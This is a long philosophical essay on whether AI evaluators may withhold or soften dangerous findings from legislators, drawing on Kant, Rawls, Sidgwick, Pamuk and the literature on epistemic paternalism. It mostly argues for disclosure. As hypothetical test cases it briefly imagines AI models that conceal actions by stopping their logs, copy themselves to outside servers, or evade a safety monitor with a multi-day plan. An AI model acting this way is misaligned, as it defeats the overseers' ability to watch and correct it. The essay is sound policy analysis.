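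Habermas would object to the evaluators' silence because citizens who lack the finding haven't really tested the law they seem to accept. Cohen would add that the silence gives the evaluators an advantage no equal citizen should have. Gutmann and Thompson would object that the problem continues after the decision is made, because people can't reopen a decision if they don't know there is anything to reopen.

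### How much evidence is enough for a warning?

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they decide there is enough evidence to accept a hypothesis. No amount of evidence proves a hypothesis beyond all possibility of error, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and this should depend on how bad a mistake would be. We want to be surer that a drug is not toxic than that a batch of belt buckles is not defective. Rudner wondered how sure the scientists of the Manhattan Project had needed to be, before the first atomic test, that it would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction. So if the evaluators reply that they only report the science, and that there was not enough evidence to justify a warning, they are still making a value judgement about how much evidence is enough.

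In philosophy, inductive risk is the chance of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. Heather Douglas, who revived the idea around 2000, showed that it also affects stages of research before a hypothesis is accepted or rejected. For example, pathologists who looked at the same rat liver slides in different years disagreed about how many showed tumours. An AI evaluator has a similar problem when a model stops logging its actions and she must record either a fault or an attempt at concealment.

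Suppose the evaluators put the chance that a new model will help somebody start an epidemic within a year of release at 5%. Let *M* be the harm of missing a real danger and *F* the harm of a false alarm. If *p* is the probability of the danger, a warning does less expected harm than silence when

*pM* > (1 − *p*)*F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

One group thinks a missed danger is four times as bad as a false alarm, perhaps because a false alarm would delay valuable medical research. Its threshold is 1/5, or 20%, so it reports "no established danger". Another group agrees about all the evidence but thinks a missed danger is 99 times as bad. Its threshold is 1%, so it reports a "serious danger". At a probability of 5%, the wording changes when a missed danger becomes 19 times as bad as a false alarm, and no test of the model can show whether a missed danger is that bad.

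A legislator who reads only the wording may vote against her own values. If she thinks a missed epidemic would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm, she should want precautions whenever the probability is above about 2%. But if she is given the report that found "no established danger", she will probably vote against them.

An evaluator who has a number, such as the 5% here, should publish it. Richard Jeffrey, another philosopher, replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can state probabilities and let other people decide what to do about them. Publishing the 5% would remove most of the problem in this example, but not all of it, because the number depends on which tests the evaluators ran and how they classified the doubtful results. Most readers will also want to know whether 5% is a lot. Pamuk (2021), in *COVID-19 and the Paradox of Scientific Advice*, observes that words like "danger"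 and "damage" mix fact with evaluation, but that if scientists avoided such words, the public could not tell whether a change was safe.

### Who should choose which uncertainties to report?

Douglas thinks scientists have a duty to consider what would happen if they were wrong, preferably using the public's values to weigh the consequences. If a pollutant might be killing people, for example, they should emphasise the danger, because missing it would be worse than a false alarm. Pamuk thinks this example is too easy, since environmental regulators already broadly agree on caution. With a new technology, there may be no agreed values for scientists to borrow, and if they have to guess the public's values, they are a poor sample of the public.

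*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) argues that AI companies and safety organisations have filled this gap by choosing risk thresholds themselves. Khlaaf and West prefer the approach of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found the analysis of nuclear risks. Starr suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the everyday risks that people accept. He thought the technologist's role in a democracy ends with measuring the risk. Khlaaf and West accuse AI safety's proponents of lowering standards to speed up military use, an accusation that is hard to reconcile with the community's best-known demand, a moratorium. But their question about who sets the threshold applies equally when the experts are too cautious. Starr separates measurement from value judgements too sharply, however, if Rudner is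 right that measuring a risk already involves judging which errors matter.

Pamuk's example is the advice on masks at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In February and March 2020, leading American health officials told the public that masks did not protect them. The evidence was uncertain. If officials understated the value of masks, the disease might spread faster, and if they overstated it, hospitals might run short of masks. The officials made this trade-off on the public's behalf without telling them. When they recommended masks in April, many people ignored the advice, and President Trump's insistence that masks were voluntary made this worse.

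Pamuk proposes that scientific advisers publish dissenting opinions, as judges on the US Supreme Court do. If 22 of the 30 evaluators favoured "no established danger" and eight favoured "serious danger", legislators would see both opinions and the reasons for them. The dissent might also describe an unlikely outcome that a consensus report would leave out for lack of evidence. Such an outcome can matter a great deal to someone who thinks it would be terrible. In her book *Politics and Expertise* (2021), she also proposes a "science court", in which a jury of citizens would give non-binding advice on policies that involve a lot of science. Oxford Political Review's *Zeynep Pamuk on Politics and Expertise* (2024) gives the example of whether to reintroduce wolves to Yellowstone National Park.

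Dissenting opinions help only if somebody in the group dissents, and thirty people who chose the same career for the same reasons may not include anyone who does. In Britain, dissent came from outside, when scientists unhappy with the government's official advisers set up a rival committee, Independent SAGE, which streamed some of its meetings and made its advice public. Pamuk credits it with pushing the official committee to publish more of its evidence. Independent SAGE could do this because outsiders could study the virus, but they cannot study an AI model that its developer has not released.

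### Would voters read it?

Most voters would not read a dissenting opinion about an AI model. In 1957 the economist Anthony Downs explained why this might be rational. If a voter has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better result is worth $50,000 to her, she can expect to gain at most half a cent from working out how to vote, which is less than her time is worth.

The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too big for them to know, and he wanted bureaus of experts to supply officials with facts. In *The Phantom Public* (1925) he limited the public's role largely to backing either those in office or their opponents in a crisis. The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of this diagnosis, but replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts who lose touch with everyone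 else become a class with interests of their own. He compared citizens to the wearer of a shoe, who knows best where it pinches even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it. Dewey thought citizens could leave research to others but needed to be able to judge what it meant for their common concerns, and that better public discussion would help them do this.

Information stewards cannot easily cite Lippmann in their support, because he wanted experts to stay separate from the people who make decisions and not to care what those people decided. An evaluator who softens a finding to get a better law does care about the decision. Voters' lack of interest doesn't justify hiding a result either, since publishing something nobody reads does no harm. People who want to hide a result usually expect somebody to read it and react badly.

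Disclosure can also work when only a few people pay attention. Journalists, opposition politicians and rival scientists have much better reasons than the average voter to read a technical report, and they can tell others what matters in it. But there is a serious worry that this no longer works. Late in life, Habermas feared that social media were breaking the public into closed groups and that the internet was undermining the newspaper business. That seems a reason to explain findings through several channels.

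There is also some evidence that ordinary people can improve a technical decision. Gutmann and Thompson describe how, in the early 1990s, an Oregon commission ranked several hundred medical treatments for poor patients, mainly by cost and benefit. It ranked capping a tooth well above removing an appendix. After a public outcry, the commission held community meetings and produced a new list, which most observers thought was better. When legislators saw which treatments they would have to cut, they found more money. The exercise was imperfect, since it took a year and the poor people whom the list would affect were largely absent.

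### When there is no time to deliberate

Someone who expects dangerous models within months may think that a year is too long. Gutmann and Thompson agree that discussion must stop at some point so that leaders can act. A legislature could even let a regulator halt a model first and justify the decision afterwards. But the legislature's slowness is no reason for evaluators to hide their result, because publishing a finding takes hardly any time.

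Closed advice is not always fast, either. In early 2020 British government modellers predicted between 250,000 and 500,000 deaths from COVID-19, yet the main advisory committee recommended no strict measures until late March. According to Pamuk, it did not seriously consider a lockdown, partly because its members believed the public would not accept one. They were guessing about a political question they could have left to others.

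Closed advice can also be fast and wrong. After swine flu killed a soldier in New Jersey in 1976, the head of the Centers for Disease Control polled his advisers by telephone and got their agreement to immunise the whole country. About 40 million Americans had the vaccine, at a cost of $135 million. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine was linked to a rare nervous disorder. Several advisers later admitted they had thought a pandemic unlikely, but policymakers did not hear this at the time. In *Unmasking Scientific Expertise*, Mills (2021) compares 1976 with 2020 and argues that urgent decisions require people to weigh risks and reconcile conflicting values as well as interpret evidence.

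Pamuk concludes that an emergency makes scrutiny more important, because science's usual checks have no time to work. She cites the American committee that advised on who should get COVID-19 vaccines first. It met in public and at first put essential workers ahead of older people, calling the difference in expected deaths "minimal". Critics pointed out that the difference was thousands of lives, and the committee quickly moved people over 75 up the list. Her case is strong when a decision can wait the days or weeks that scrutiny takes. But if the evaluators found a model copying itself to outside servers, they should telephone the authorities before drafting anything for the public.

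### Closed rooms in an open system

Jane Mansbridge, Dennis Thompson and their co-authors argued in 2012 that we should judge deliberation across a whole political system. A part that looks undemocratic on its own may help the whole to reason better. Experts who meet in private, for example, can admit doubts and change their minds without embarrassment, and Pamuk accepts that secrecy can improve discussion in small groups. The thirty evaluators could say that they are such a part, because they argue carefully in private and give the public a better conclusion than it would have reached by itself.

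Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, warns that the reasons for wanting decisions to be deliberative can conflict with the reasons for wanting them to be democratic. A closed panel might reason better than the public and still leave the public out, so it matters what the panel shares. A jury deliberates in secret, but it usually hears the evidence in open court. Evaluators who withhold their result, by contrast, keep the evidence to themselves and let others see at most their advice.

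Mansbridge and her co-authors list this kind of separation, in which good reasons in one part of a deliberative system never reach the others, among the ways such a system can fail. Habermas likewise thought that public debate could make decisions legitimate in a complex society only if the media were independent and if informed elites and civil society could respond to each other, but civil society cannot respond to a finding it has never heard of. Pamuk's compromise would let the evaluators keep their discussions private if they published their unresolved disagreements. It would work well if they also published the result.

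Gutmann and Thompson leave more room for secrecy, allowing governments to rely on secret evidence if there are good reasons for the secrecy and people can challenge the evidence later. The evaluators might meet these conditions by explaining why they were withholding the result and setting a date for its release. But the Bush administration relied partly on secret intelligence to justify invading Iraq in 2003, and the invasion had already happened when critics were able to challenge the case for war and found it inadequate. A release date for an AI finding is similarly of little use if it falls after the decision the finding should have informed, especially if that decision let a company publish a model that nobody can then recall.

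## Could a policy of concealment be stated in public?

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates proposes telling the people of his ideal city a "noble lie". According to the story, they all grew inside the earth, and the god who made them mixed gold into the souls of future rulers, silver into those of soldiers, and iron or bronze into everyone else's. Socrates hopes that people will then accept their places, and that in time even the rulers will believe the story.

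The lie would probably fail if the rulers first told the farmers that it was designed to keep them quiet. Some philosophers think a policy that depends on secrecy is unjust for that reason. Others think a policy can be right even if it would fail once people knew about it. The dispute matters for information stewards because they can hide their policy as well as the facts it covers.

### Sidgwick's secret exceptions

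The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick was a utilitarian, so he thought the right act was the one that produced the most happiness overall. Utilitarians have good reason to support ordinary moral rules, such as the rule against lying, because people need to trust one another. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Sidgwick asked what utilitarians should do when breaking a rule would produce more happiness than keeping it.

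Some exceptions to the rule against lying can be public. A utilitarian might think it right to lie to someone who asks how he voted in a secret ballot. If such lies make people distrust all answers to that question, the distrust helps keep the ballot secret. Anybody could know about this exception and follow it, so it is part of a more complicated general rule.

Other acts do good only while few people do them. Sidgwick compared lying with celibacy. Universal celibacy would end the human race, but we can safely tell everyone that celibacy is permissible, because most people will still want to marry. Telling everyone that lying is permissible would weaken their reluctance to lie, which rests on the belief that lying is wrong. A utilitarian who tells a beneficial lie may therefore also have to hide the principle that justifies it.

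Sidgwick concluded that it may be right "to do and privately recommend" what it would be wrong to advocate openly. He thought it may even be right to do what it would be wrong to recommend in private, if one can expect perfect secrecy. Because this doctrine could do harm if many people believed it, he thought it should "itself be kept esoteric", though he published it in a book for philosophers.

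Bernard Williams called this outlook "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. In it, a small class of utilitarians manages a population that lives by simpler rules and does not know what the rules are for. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), he objected to the elitism and doubted that anyone could keep the theory and the practice apart. A rule against lying works because people think honesty matters in itself, and it is hard to keep believing that while regarding honesty as a useful device. The philosopher David Luban preferred the name "conspiratorial utilitarianism", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), because the governed are not supposed to know that anything is hidden from them.

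Sidgwick was more cautious than these names suggest. He thought a conscientious person could very rarely be sure that a secret exception would do no harm. Concealment weakens the concealer's habit of telling the truth, and people cannot discourage harmful acts they never hear about. He also noticed that when a profession relaxes a moral rule for its own members, it usually does so for their convenience rather than the public's benefit. Evaluators who agree among themselves that candour with legislators is naive should worry that they are doing the same.

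### The tests of Kant and Rawls

Immanuel Kant thought that a need for secrecy was a sign of injustice. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he held that actions affecting other people's rights are "wrong if their maxim is incompatible with publicity". A maxim is the principle a person acts on. One of his examples is a large state that plans to absorb a small neighbour that separates two parts of its territory. If the large state announced its principle, small states would unite against it and other powers might compete for the same land, so the plan would fail. Kant's test is a thought experiment, so nobody has to actually announce the principle.

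If the thirty evaluators hid their result because they feared that legislators would respond with a foolish ban, Kant's argument would count against them.

1. Their maxim is to keep legislators from learning facts that might lead them to pass a law the evaluators oppose.
2. If the evaluators announced this maxim, legislators would stop treating their silence as good news. They would demand the results or find other advisers.
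3. The concealment would then no longer prevent the ban, so announcing the maxim would defeat its purpose.
4. The maxim affects other people's rights, including their right to govern themselves, so it is wrong to act on it.

John Rawls made publicity a condition on principles of justice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their place in it, and required them to assume that everyone would know which principles they had chosen. The philosopher Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), says that Rawls traced the idea to Kant. Rawls's condition rules out secretly managing people's beliefs at an earlier stage than Kant's test does.

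1. People choose the principles that govern political power on the understanding that everyone will know them.
2. So they cannot choose a principle that works only if most people are unaware of it.
3. "Experts may manage what voters believe when this leads to better laws" is such a principle, because voters who knew of it would discount whatever the experts told them.
4. So a just society cannot adopt it.

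A private evaluator could object that Rawls was writing about a society's basic institutions, not a nonprofit's policies. But Rawls also wanted citizens to defend laws to one another by appealing to "ascertainable evidence and facts open to public view" (quoted in Sagar 2007, *On Combating the Abuse of State Secrecy*). Citizens cannot do this if the evaluators are hiding the main evidence about a law, whether or not the evaluators count as a basic institution.

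### Can it be right to do something and right for others to condemn it?

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), defend Sidgwick against all these critics. Like him, they think an act's consequences determine whether it is right, and that these include what happens when people find out about it. An act might therefore do good if it is kept secret but do harm if other people find out and copy it or lose trust. They agree that there are usually strong reasons for openness.

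They accept an odd result of their view, which is that someone may be right to break a moral rule in secret and yet, if bad luck exposes her, "ought to encounter a hostile public reaction" (from their 2014 book, quoted in Hooker 2016, *Wrongness, Evolutionary Debunking, Public Rules*). Otherwise, they say, people would conclude that the rule no longer held. So the evaluators might be right to hide their result even if journalists would be right to condemn them for it.

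Hooker thinks an act is wrong if it breaks the rules that would do the most good if nearly everyone accepted them. People must be able to teach and discuss these rules openly. He points out that de Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that public rules should guide everyday decisions, and that we should not blame people for following the best ones. He adds that we normally think an act is wrong only if it deserves blame. If public rules settle what deserves blame, they also settle what is wrong, so a secret act that breaks them cannot be right.

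De Lazari-Radek and Singer can escape this argument by treating blame as an act to be judged by its consequences, like any other. Hooker finds this hard to believe, because we blame people for what they did, not for the good that blaming them will do. He imagines a paralysed man on his deathbed who realises he has acted wrongly for most of his life. Blaming himself would help nobody, so a consistent utilitarian must say he shouldn't blame himself. Yet de Lazari-Radek and Singer also say that our consciences ought to reproach us when we have done wrong.

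Hooker admits that his own view looks weaker if people differ enormously in ability. De Lazari-Radek and Singer borrow an example in which one genius lives among a million people who can follow only very simple rules, and it seems odd to hold the genius to those rules. The thirty evaluators needn't be any cleverer than the legislators, although an information steward may be tempted to see herself as the genius. The evaluators have information that the legislators lack, and they could share it in an afternoon.

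The philosophical dispute is still open. Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual arguments for requiring moral theories to be public fail, and someone who cares only about consequences can reject Hooker's link between wrongness and blame. But people who defend esoteric morality in public invite doubts about their own sincerity. In *Singer and the Noble Lie*, the economist Bryan Caplan notes that Singer now suggests giving roughly 10% of income to charity, much less than his principles seem to require. Caplan suspects him of understating what utilitarianism demands to avoid putting people off. This is only a suspicion, but a denial from Singer would do little to remove it, since someone who believed in esoteric morality might deny it even if it were true.

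AI safety researchers who were known to hold the doctrine would have the same trouble reassuring a legislature. They might also have trouble relying on each other. Sidgwick thought the need for secrecy would disappear in a community of enlightened utilitarians, but the philosopher Adrian Piper replied that its members could not rely on one another's promises if they knew each promise depended on a fresh calculation.

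### Surprise inspections and approved secrets

Kant's test is too strict if we apply it to every detail of a plan. A police raid on the mafia would fail if the date were announced, but that does not make the raid unjust. Similarly, an inspector may need to visit an AI company without warning, and an evaluator may need to hide her test questions so that developers cannot train a model to answer them.

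One solution is to state the maxim more generally. The police can announce that they will keep the dates of raids secret until afterwards, and the raids will still work. But almost any maxim can pass Kant's publicity test if its author words it vaguely enough. The *Stanford Encyclopedia* suggests that "any means should be deemed appropriate if they serve the utilitarian ideal" might pass, and that maxim would cover all of Sidgwick's secret exceptions. Kant did not explain how general a maxim should be.

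Luban has a better solution. He thinks that if a policy would fail once made public, this counts against it only if the people who would make it fail have at least partly good moral grounds for doing so. Gangsters who hide from a raid have no such grounds, while legislators who stop trusting an adviser because she has been steering them have excellent ones.

The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1999) argued in *Democratic Secrecy* that citizens need openness to hold officials to account, but that some of the policies they want will fail without secrecy. He proposed second-order publicity, which is openness about the existence of a secrecy policy, its rules and the reasons for it, but not about the secrets themselves. For example, citizens can approve the use of unmarked police cars without knowing which cars are unmarked. In an earlier book that Sagar quotes, Gutmann and Thompson wrote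 that officials may hide the details of a policy but not the policy itself, and must admit that they are hiding the details. Citizens must also be able to decide on the policy in advance and review the details afterwards.

Sagar has two objections. First, some secrets stop working if anyone admits they exist. Second, somebody has to judge how much harm it would do to disclose a secret, or even to give reasons for keeping it, and that is usually the government that wants to keep it. He compares this to "asking the suspect to provide the evidence". He notes that American governments refused for half a century to give even the most general information about the intelligence agencies' budget.

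The first objection has a partial answer. A public rule can let an agency refuse to confirm or deny that a document exists, as American law does, as long as people can debate the grounds for refusal and somebody checks how the agency uses them. The second objection is harder to answer, and it applies to AI evaluators whenever they are the only people who can say how dangerous their own findings would be.

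### Two policies for the thirty evaluators

Suppose the group had published a rule before testing any models. The rule allows the group to delay publishing a finding for up to 90 days if publication could help criminals or hostile laboratories. The group must announce when a delay begins, and when the delay ends it must publish the finding and its reasons for the delay. The group then discovers that a model can do months of research alone, and announces a delay.

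This rule passes Kant's test. Its purpose is to give the developer time to protect the model from theft, and it can still do that after everyone has read it. Unlike the committee in the licensing example, legislators know that evidence is missing, so they can postpone a vote, ask for a confidential briefing or complain that 90 days is too long.

However, announcing a delay gives something away. Suppose one test in ten produces a dangerous finding. If the group delays only dangerous findings, a rival laboratory that sees a delay knows what it means. If the group also delays a third of its harmless findings, chosen at random, then 10% of all findings are dangerous and delayed and 30% are harmless and delayed. The chance that a delayed finding is dangerous is now

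0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3) = 25%.

If the group delays everything, the rival learns nothing from a delay, but legislators get all their evidence 90 days late. The extra delays also confuse legislators as much as they confuse rivals, so confidential briefings become more important. METR's early 2026 assessment used a different compromise, in which readers knew that companies could withdraw without an announcement but not whether any had.

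Suppose instead that the group has published no rule. Its members privately agree to tell legislators that there is no cause for alarm, because they expect an alarmed legislature to pass a bad law. Legislators do not know there is a secret, so they cannot object to it or arrange to review it later.

Announcing this agreement would make it ineffective. A committee that puts the chance of danger at 20% might sensibly lower its estimate to 5% after hearing a reassurance from an honest evaluator, but it should stay at 20% if it knows that she would have said the same whatever she had found. The agreement also fails Luban's version of the test, since legislators have good reason to ignore such a witness. Stating the agreement more generally doesn't help, because if experts announced that they would reassure legislators whenever this led to better laws, legislators would have to doubt the honest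 reassurances as well.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could reply that the agreement was never meant to be public, and that only its consequences matter. But then the group needs to be confident that the agreement will stay secret. If each of the thirty members independently has a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that someone does is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%, rising to about 70% over two years. Few secrets kept by thirty people meet Sidgwick's condition that the agent can reasonably expect perfect secrecy. If this one came out, legislators might well ignore the group's next warning.

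The members might also say that the danger is too great for such scruples. This is an appeal to threshold deontology, which an article on state secrecy in the Blog of the APA (2026) describes as the view that moral constraints hold until the consequences of respecting them become bad enough. Even if this view is true, a group that believes in such a threshold can publish the threshold in advance, as part of a rule about emergencies. If its members would rather not, they should ask whether they expect people to object, and whether those people would be right.

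### When the powerful can afford to be open

Kant's test is too lenient towards people whom nobody can resist. He noted that a ruler with irresistible power can announce that he will punish rebellion with death, because the announcement will not weaken him. Similarly, a large state could announce a plan to absorb its neighbour if it knew that nobody would intervene. An AI company that controlled the only model of its kind could openly say that it would publish flattering test results and withhold the rest, since its customers might keep paying even if they disliked the policy.

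Kant claimed only that policies that fail his test are unjust, not that every policy that passes is just. Second-order publicity is more demanding, since citizens must have a chance to reject the policy, but it does not guarantee justice either. Sagar observes that under Gutmann and Thompson's criterion, a government that wanted secret prisons would need citizens to approve having them, but not to approve the details of any one prison. A frightened majority might well approve, leaving the prisoners no better off.

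A related weakness of the announced rule of delay is that nobody outside the group agreed to it. The same is true of the policy at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that announced it would keep most of its new research private. *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) argues that when a democracy gives citizens a legal right to government information, it also sets the limits of that right, so the same democratic authority can support both openness and secrecy. Private evaluators can't claim that authority for a rule they wrote themselves, though a legislature or a court might supply it. Until one does, legislators who think 90 days is too long can complain, but they can't make the group publish sooner.

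## Epistemic paternalism: withholding information for people's own good

A group that hides a result may say it is protecting the people it hides the result from. Doctors used to reason like this. Moore (2018), in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*, describes a 1961 survey in which 90% of doctors who diagnosed cancer said they would choose not to tell the patient. Some feared, without evidence, that patients would kill themselves, and others felt that treatment was futile.

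Those doctors were ordinary paternalists, who interfere with people's choices for the sake of their welfare. The thirty evaluators may instead worry that voters who read about a model doing months of research alone will decide that catastrophe is weeks away, and so will be further from the truth than before. If the evaluators stay silent for that reason, they are practising epistemic paternalism, which means interfering with people's inquiry, without consulting them, to improve their beliefs.

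### What judges keep from juries

The philosopher Alvin Goldman introduced the idea in 1991. He thought courts were right to break a plausible rule, that someone who controls the evidence another person will use to answer a question should hand over everything relevant if they can easily do so. Judges keep hearsay and details of a defendant's past crimes from jurors, although some of it is relevant. A man with three convictions for burglary is more likely than a random stranger to have committed a fourth. But jurors may give the convictions far too much weight, and if so they will reach the truth more often without knowing about them.

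Ahlstrom-Vij (2013), in *Epistemic Paternalism*, defended the idea at book length. Croce (2018), in *Epistemic paternalism and the service conception of epistemic authority*, sets out his definition, under which a practice is epistemically paternalistic if it meets three conditions:

1. It interferes with people's freedom to conduct their inquiry as they see fit.
2. The interferer does not consult them about whether to interfere.
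3. The interferer's purpose is to make them epistemically better off, for example by giving them more true beliefs and fewer false ones.

A judge who excludes a defendant's record meets all three conditions. Interference is hard to define, however, since every summary leaves something out. Joshi (2025), in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers*, thinks researchers avoid paternalism if their summary is representative and other people can easily find what it omits. He is unsure about a report that mentions an important finding only in footnote 38. An evaluator who moves a failed test to an appendix is a similarly unclear case.

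In *What's Epistemic about Epistemic Paternalism?*, Jackson objects to the consultation condition. If I ask whether you mind my interfering, you say yes, and I interfere anyway, I have consulted you but am still being paternalistic. She thinks the test should be whether people consent. The benefit condition concerns only the interferer's aim, so a judge who excludes evidence to help the jury but misleads it instead is still an epistemic paternalist.

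The jury is a weaker precedent for AI evaluators than it looks. Bernal and Axtell (2020) point out in *Epistemic Paternalism* that people who serve as jurors accept that the court will keep some information from them. The lawyers on both sides usually know what the judge has excluded and can argue about it. Joshi adds that a trial has one overriding question, and that jurors can presumably look up whatever they like afterwards. A public that has never heard of the evaluators' result has none of these protections. Goldman himself thought the case for controlling evidence depended on who the controller was, how much they controlled and what rights citizens had.

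### When Ahlstrom-Vij would allow it

Ahlstrom-Vij thinks that giving people good advice and letting them decide whether to follow it often fails, because we overestimate our own reasoning and don't see that we need the same help as everyone else. Doctors who trust their own judgement too much, for instance, may ignore a statistical model that would improve their diagnoses, so a health department might require them to use it.

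He holds that such interference is justified if it meets two conditions. Under the burden-of-proof condition, the interferers must be able to show from the available evidence that everyone affected is highly likely to be better off than under the alternatives. Under the alignment condition, the interferers' moral and practical reasons must either support the interference too or have no bearing on it.

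The evaluators would find the burden-of-proof condition hard to meet. They would need evidence from experiments or surveys that the public misreads findings like theirs. They would also have to show that withholding the result benefits everyone, but some legislators and rival scientists would have understood it and are worse off for not seeing it. Instead of withholding the result, the evaluators could publish it with a clear explanation of what it does not show.

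The alignment condition is even harder to meet, because citizens have a strong moral claim to see the evidence behind laws that will bind them. Ahlstrom-Vij admits that an interference can sometimes be justified without meeting this condition, since a weak moral reason against it might be outweighed by a strong epistemic reason for it. So the evaluators' silence could still be justified if it fails the condition, but they would have to weigh the public's claim against the mistakes they hope to prevent. The condition was attractive partly because meeting it makes that kind of weighing unnecessary.

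Goldman also required the controller to be an expert, meaning someone who has, or can find, true answers to the main questions in a field. Croce replies that expertise is neither necessary nor sufficient. A good paternalist needs to know what will help a particular audience, which is a different skill. An evaluator may be very good at testing AI models but bad at predicting how a senator will interpret the results.

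### One report, two questions

Even an evaluator who knew exactly how a report would change people's minds about one question might forget the other questions it bears on. Joshi calls the resulting mistakes epistemic spillovers. He borrows the word from economics, where a spillover is a harm or benefit to people outside a transaction, such as pollution from a factory. An epistemic spillover first affects the same person's other beliefs.

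In Joshi's example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth murdered Green and wants to convince Peacock of it. A witness saw Scarlett leaving the mansion that evening. Mustard hides this from Peacock because he thinks she is prejudiced against Scarlett and would blame her for the murder. But Peacock knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, and Mustard doesn't. By hiding the sighting, he leads Peacock to the truth about the murder but keeps her from realising that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud.

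The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose evaluators write a report on how a model evaded a safety method, such as monitoring. After weighing all the evidence, they estimate a 20% chance of a catastrophically dangerous model within two years. The public, which has not seen the report, guesses 15%. The evaluators correctly predict that reading the report would frighten people into guessing 60%, so they withhold it. On this question, the public's guess stays 5 percentage points from the best estimate instead of moving to 40 points away.

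But the report also bears on whether the safety method works. Everyone starts by giving this a probability of 50%. A report like this one is 20% likely if the method works and 80% likely if it does not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, says that somebody who reads the report should now put the chance that the method works at

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.1 / 0.5 = 20%.

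People who have not read it stay at 50%.

| Question | Best estimate | Public with the report | Public without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will there be a catastrophically dangerous model within two years? | 20% | 60% | 15% |
| Does the safety method work? | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Now suppose the legislature is considering a policy that lets companies release more powerful models as long as they use the method. The policy will produce a gain of $30 billion if the method works and a loss of $20 billion if it doesn't, so it is worth adopting if the chance that the method works is above 40% (0.4 × 30 = 0.6 × 20). Legislators who have not seen the report expect a gain of $5 billion and vote for the policy. If they had seen it, they would have expected a loss of $10 billion and voted against. By withholding the report, the evaluators have saved the public from a large mistake about timing but have also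 helped to pass a bad policy.

They might try to avoid this by publishing the part of the report about the method and omitting the part about timing. That works if the two parts can be separated. But if the model evaded the monitoring by carrying out a plan over several days, the same fact shows both that the method is weak and that the model is advanced.

An expert could be confident of avoiding spillovers only if she knew every important question the evidence bears on and what her audience already believes. Joshi doubts that many experts know either. Expertise is narrow, while a policy on AI may involve economics, military strategy and law as well as computer science. An expert who guesses how a finding will affect people's views on all of these is working outside her own field. Joshi gives the example of Linus Pauling, who won a Nobel Prize in chemistry and then claimed, without good evidence,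 that large doses of vitamin C could cure cancer. To show that experts may also misjudge their audience, Joshi cites American studies in which political partisans thought the other side was more extreme than it was. Those most active in trying to persuade people misjudged their opponents more.

Spillovers can also be good, since hiding a report might prevent a second mistake as well as the first. Joshi replies that people interpret most new evidence reasonably well, so taking it away usually makes their beliefs worse. This is true of everyday evidence, such as wet streets as a sign of rain, but less certain for technical findings about AI. Readers who panic about timing may also overreact to the bad news about the safety method. If they put its chance of working at 5%, they would still vote the right way in the example above but wrongly reject a policy that needed only a 10% chance. Joshi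 also argues that someone who hides evidence is partly responsible for the harm that follows, and that lucky benefits elsewhere do not cancel this. He treats spillovers as a strong but not absolute reason against epistemic paternalism. The reason is weakest where the evidence matters to only one field and the expert knows that field well.

Simpson (2022), in *Norms of Inquiry, Student-Led Learning, and Epistemic Paternalism*, accepts that courts may control evidence but opposes doing so on a larger scale, because people's interests change as they learn. He imagines overhearing a woman in a library say that she wants to read about the Vietnam War, and hiding an unreliable book before she reaches the shelf. This may help her if she wants only an accurate history of the war. But she might have become interested in something else that the book covers well, and the person hiding it could have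 found this out by talking to her. A legislator who starts by asking when dangerous models will arrive may end up asking who should be liable for them, so evaluators cannot know in advance which findings she will need.

Joshi recommends a gentler technique, evidential preemption, which the philosopher Endre Begby has discussed. An expert who expects people to overrate a piece of evidence discloses it and explains that the research has already taken it into account. The evaluators could publish the report and say prominently that some readers will think a dangerous model is imminent, that they considered this, and that their estimate is still 20%. Some readers will panic anyway, but the legislators will know that the safety method probably doesn't work.

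### Should scientists play along with a false picture of science?

The philosopher Stephen John, in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, published in 2018, is more sympathetic to concealment. He denies that scientists have any basic duty to be sincere, open, honest or transparent. His argument against openness, as Moore and Figdor (2023), in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication*, describe it, goes roughly as follows:

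1. Most of us cannot check scientific claims, so we accept them if we think that scientific institutions are working properly and that a claim which meets their standards deserves belief.
2. Many people have a false picture of how science works when it works properly. They may think, for example, that good scientists are never dogmatic, although a new theory often needs stubborn supporters until the evidence comes in.
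3. When these people see how scientists really behave, they may wrongly conclude that the institution is failing and reject claims that are true.
4. So openness can leave people with worse beliefs than they would have had without it.

John's main example is "Climategate". In 2009, just before an international climate summit, someone published a large number of emails between climate scientists. One mentioned a "trick" to "hide the decline", and another promised to keep two papers out of a major report on climate change. Moore thinks the emails showed nothing like corruption or fraud, but they looked terrible to people who did not know how scientists talk in private. The thirty evaluators presumably also argue in private about whether a strange test run counts as a failure, and a reader who expects science to be tidy might take a record of those arguments as proof that they rigged the result.

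John goes further on honesty. He agrees that scientists should normally admit their uncertainty, but argues that politicians and the public want clear answers and may see doubt as a sign of incompetence. A falsely precise forecast might therefore bring them closer to the truth than an honest range would. John calls this "well-leading" people, as opposed to misleading them. His argument that scientists need not always be sincere is easier to accept, since a spokeswoman can properly announce her committee's consensus even if she privately disagrees.

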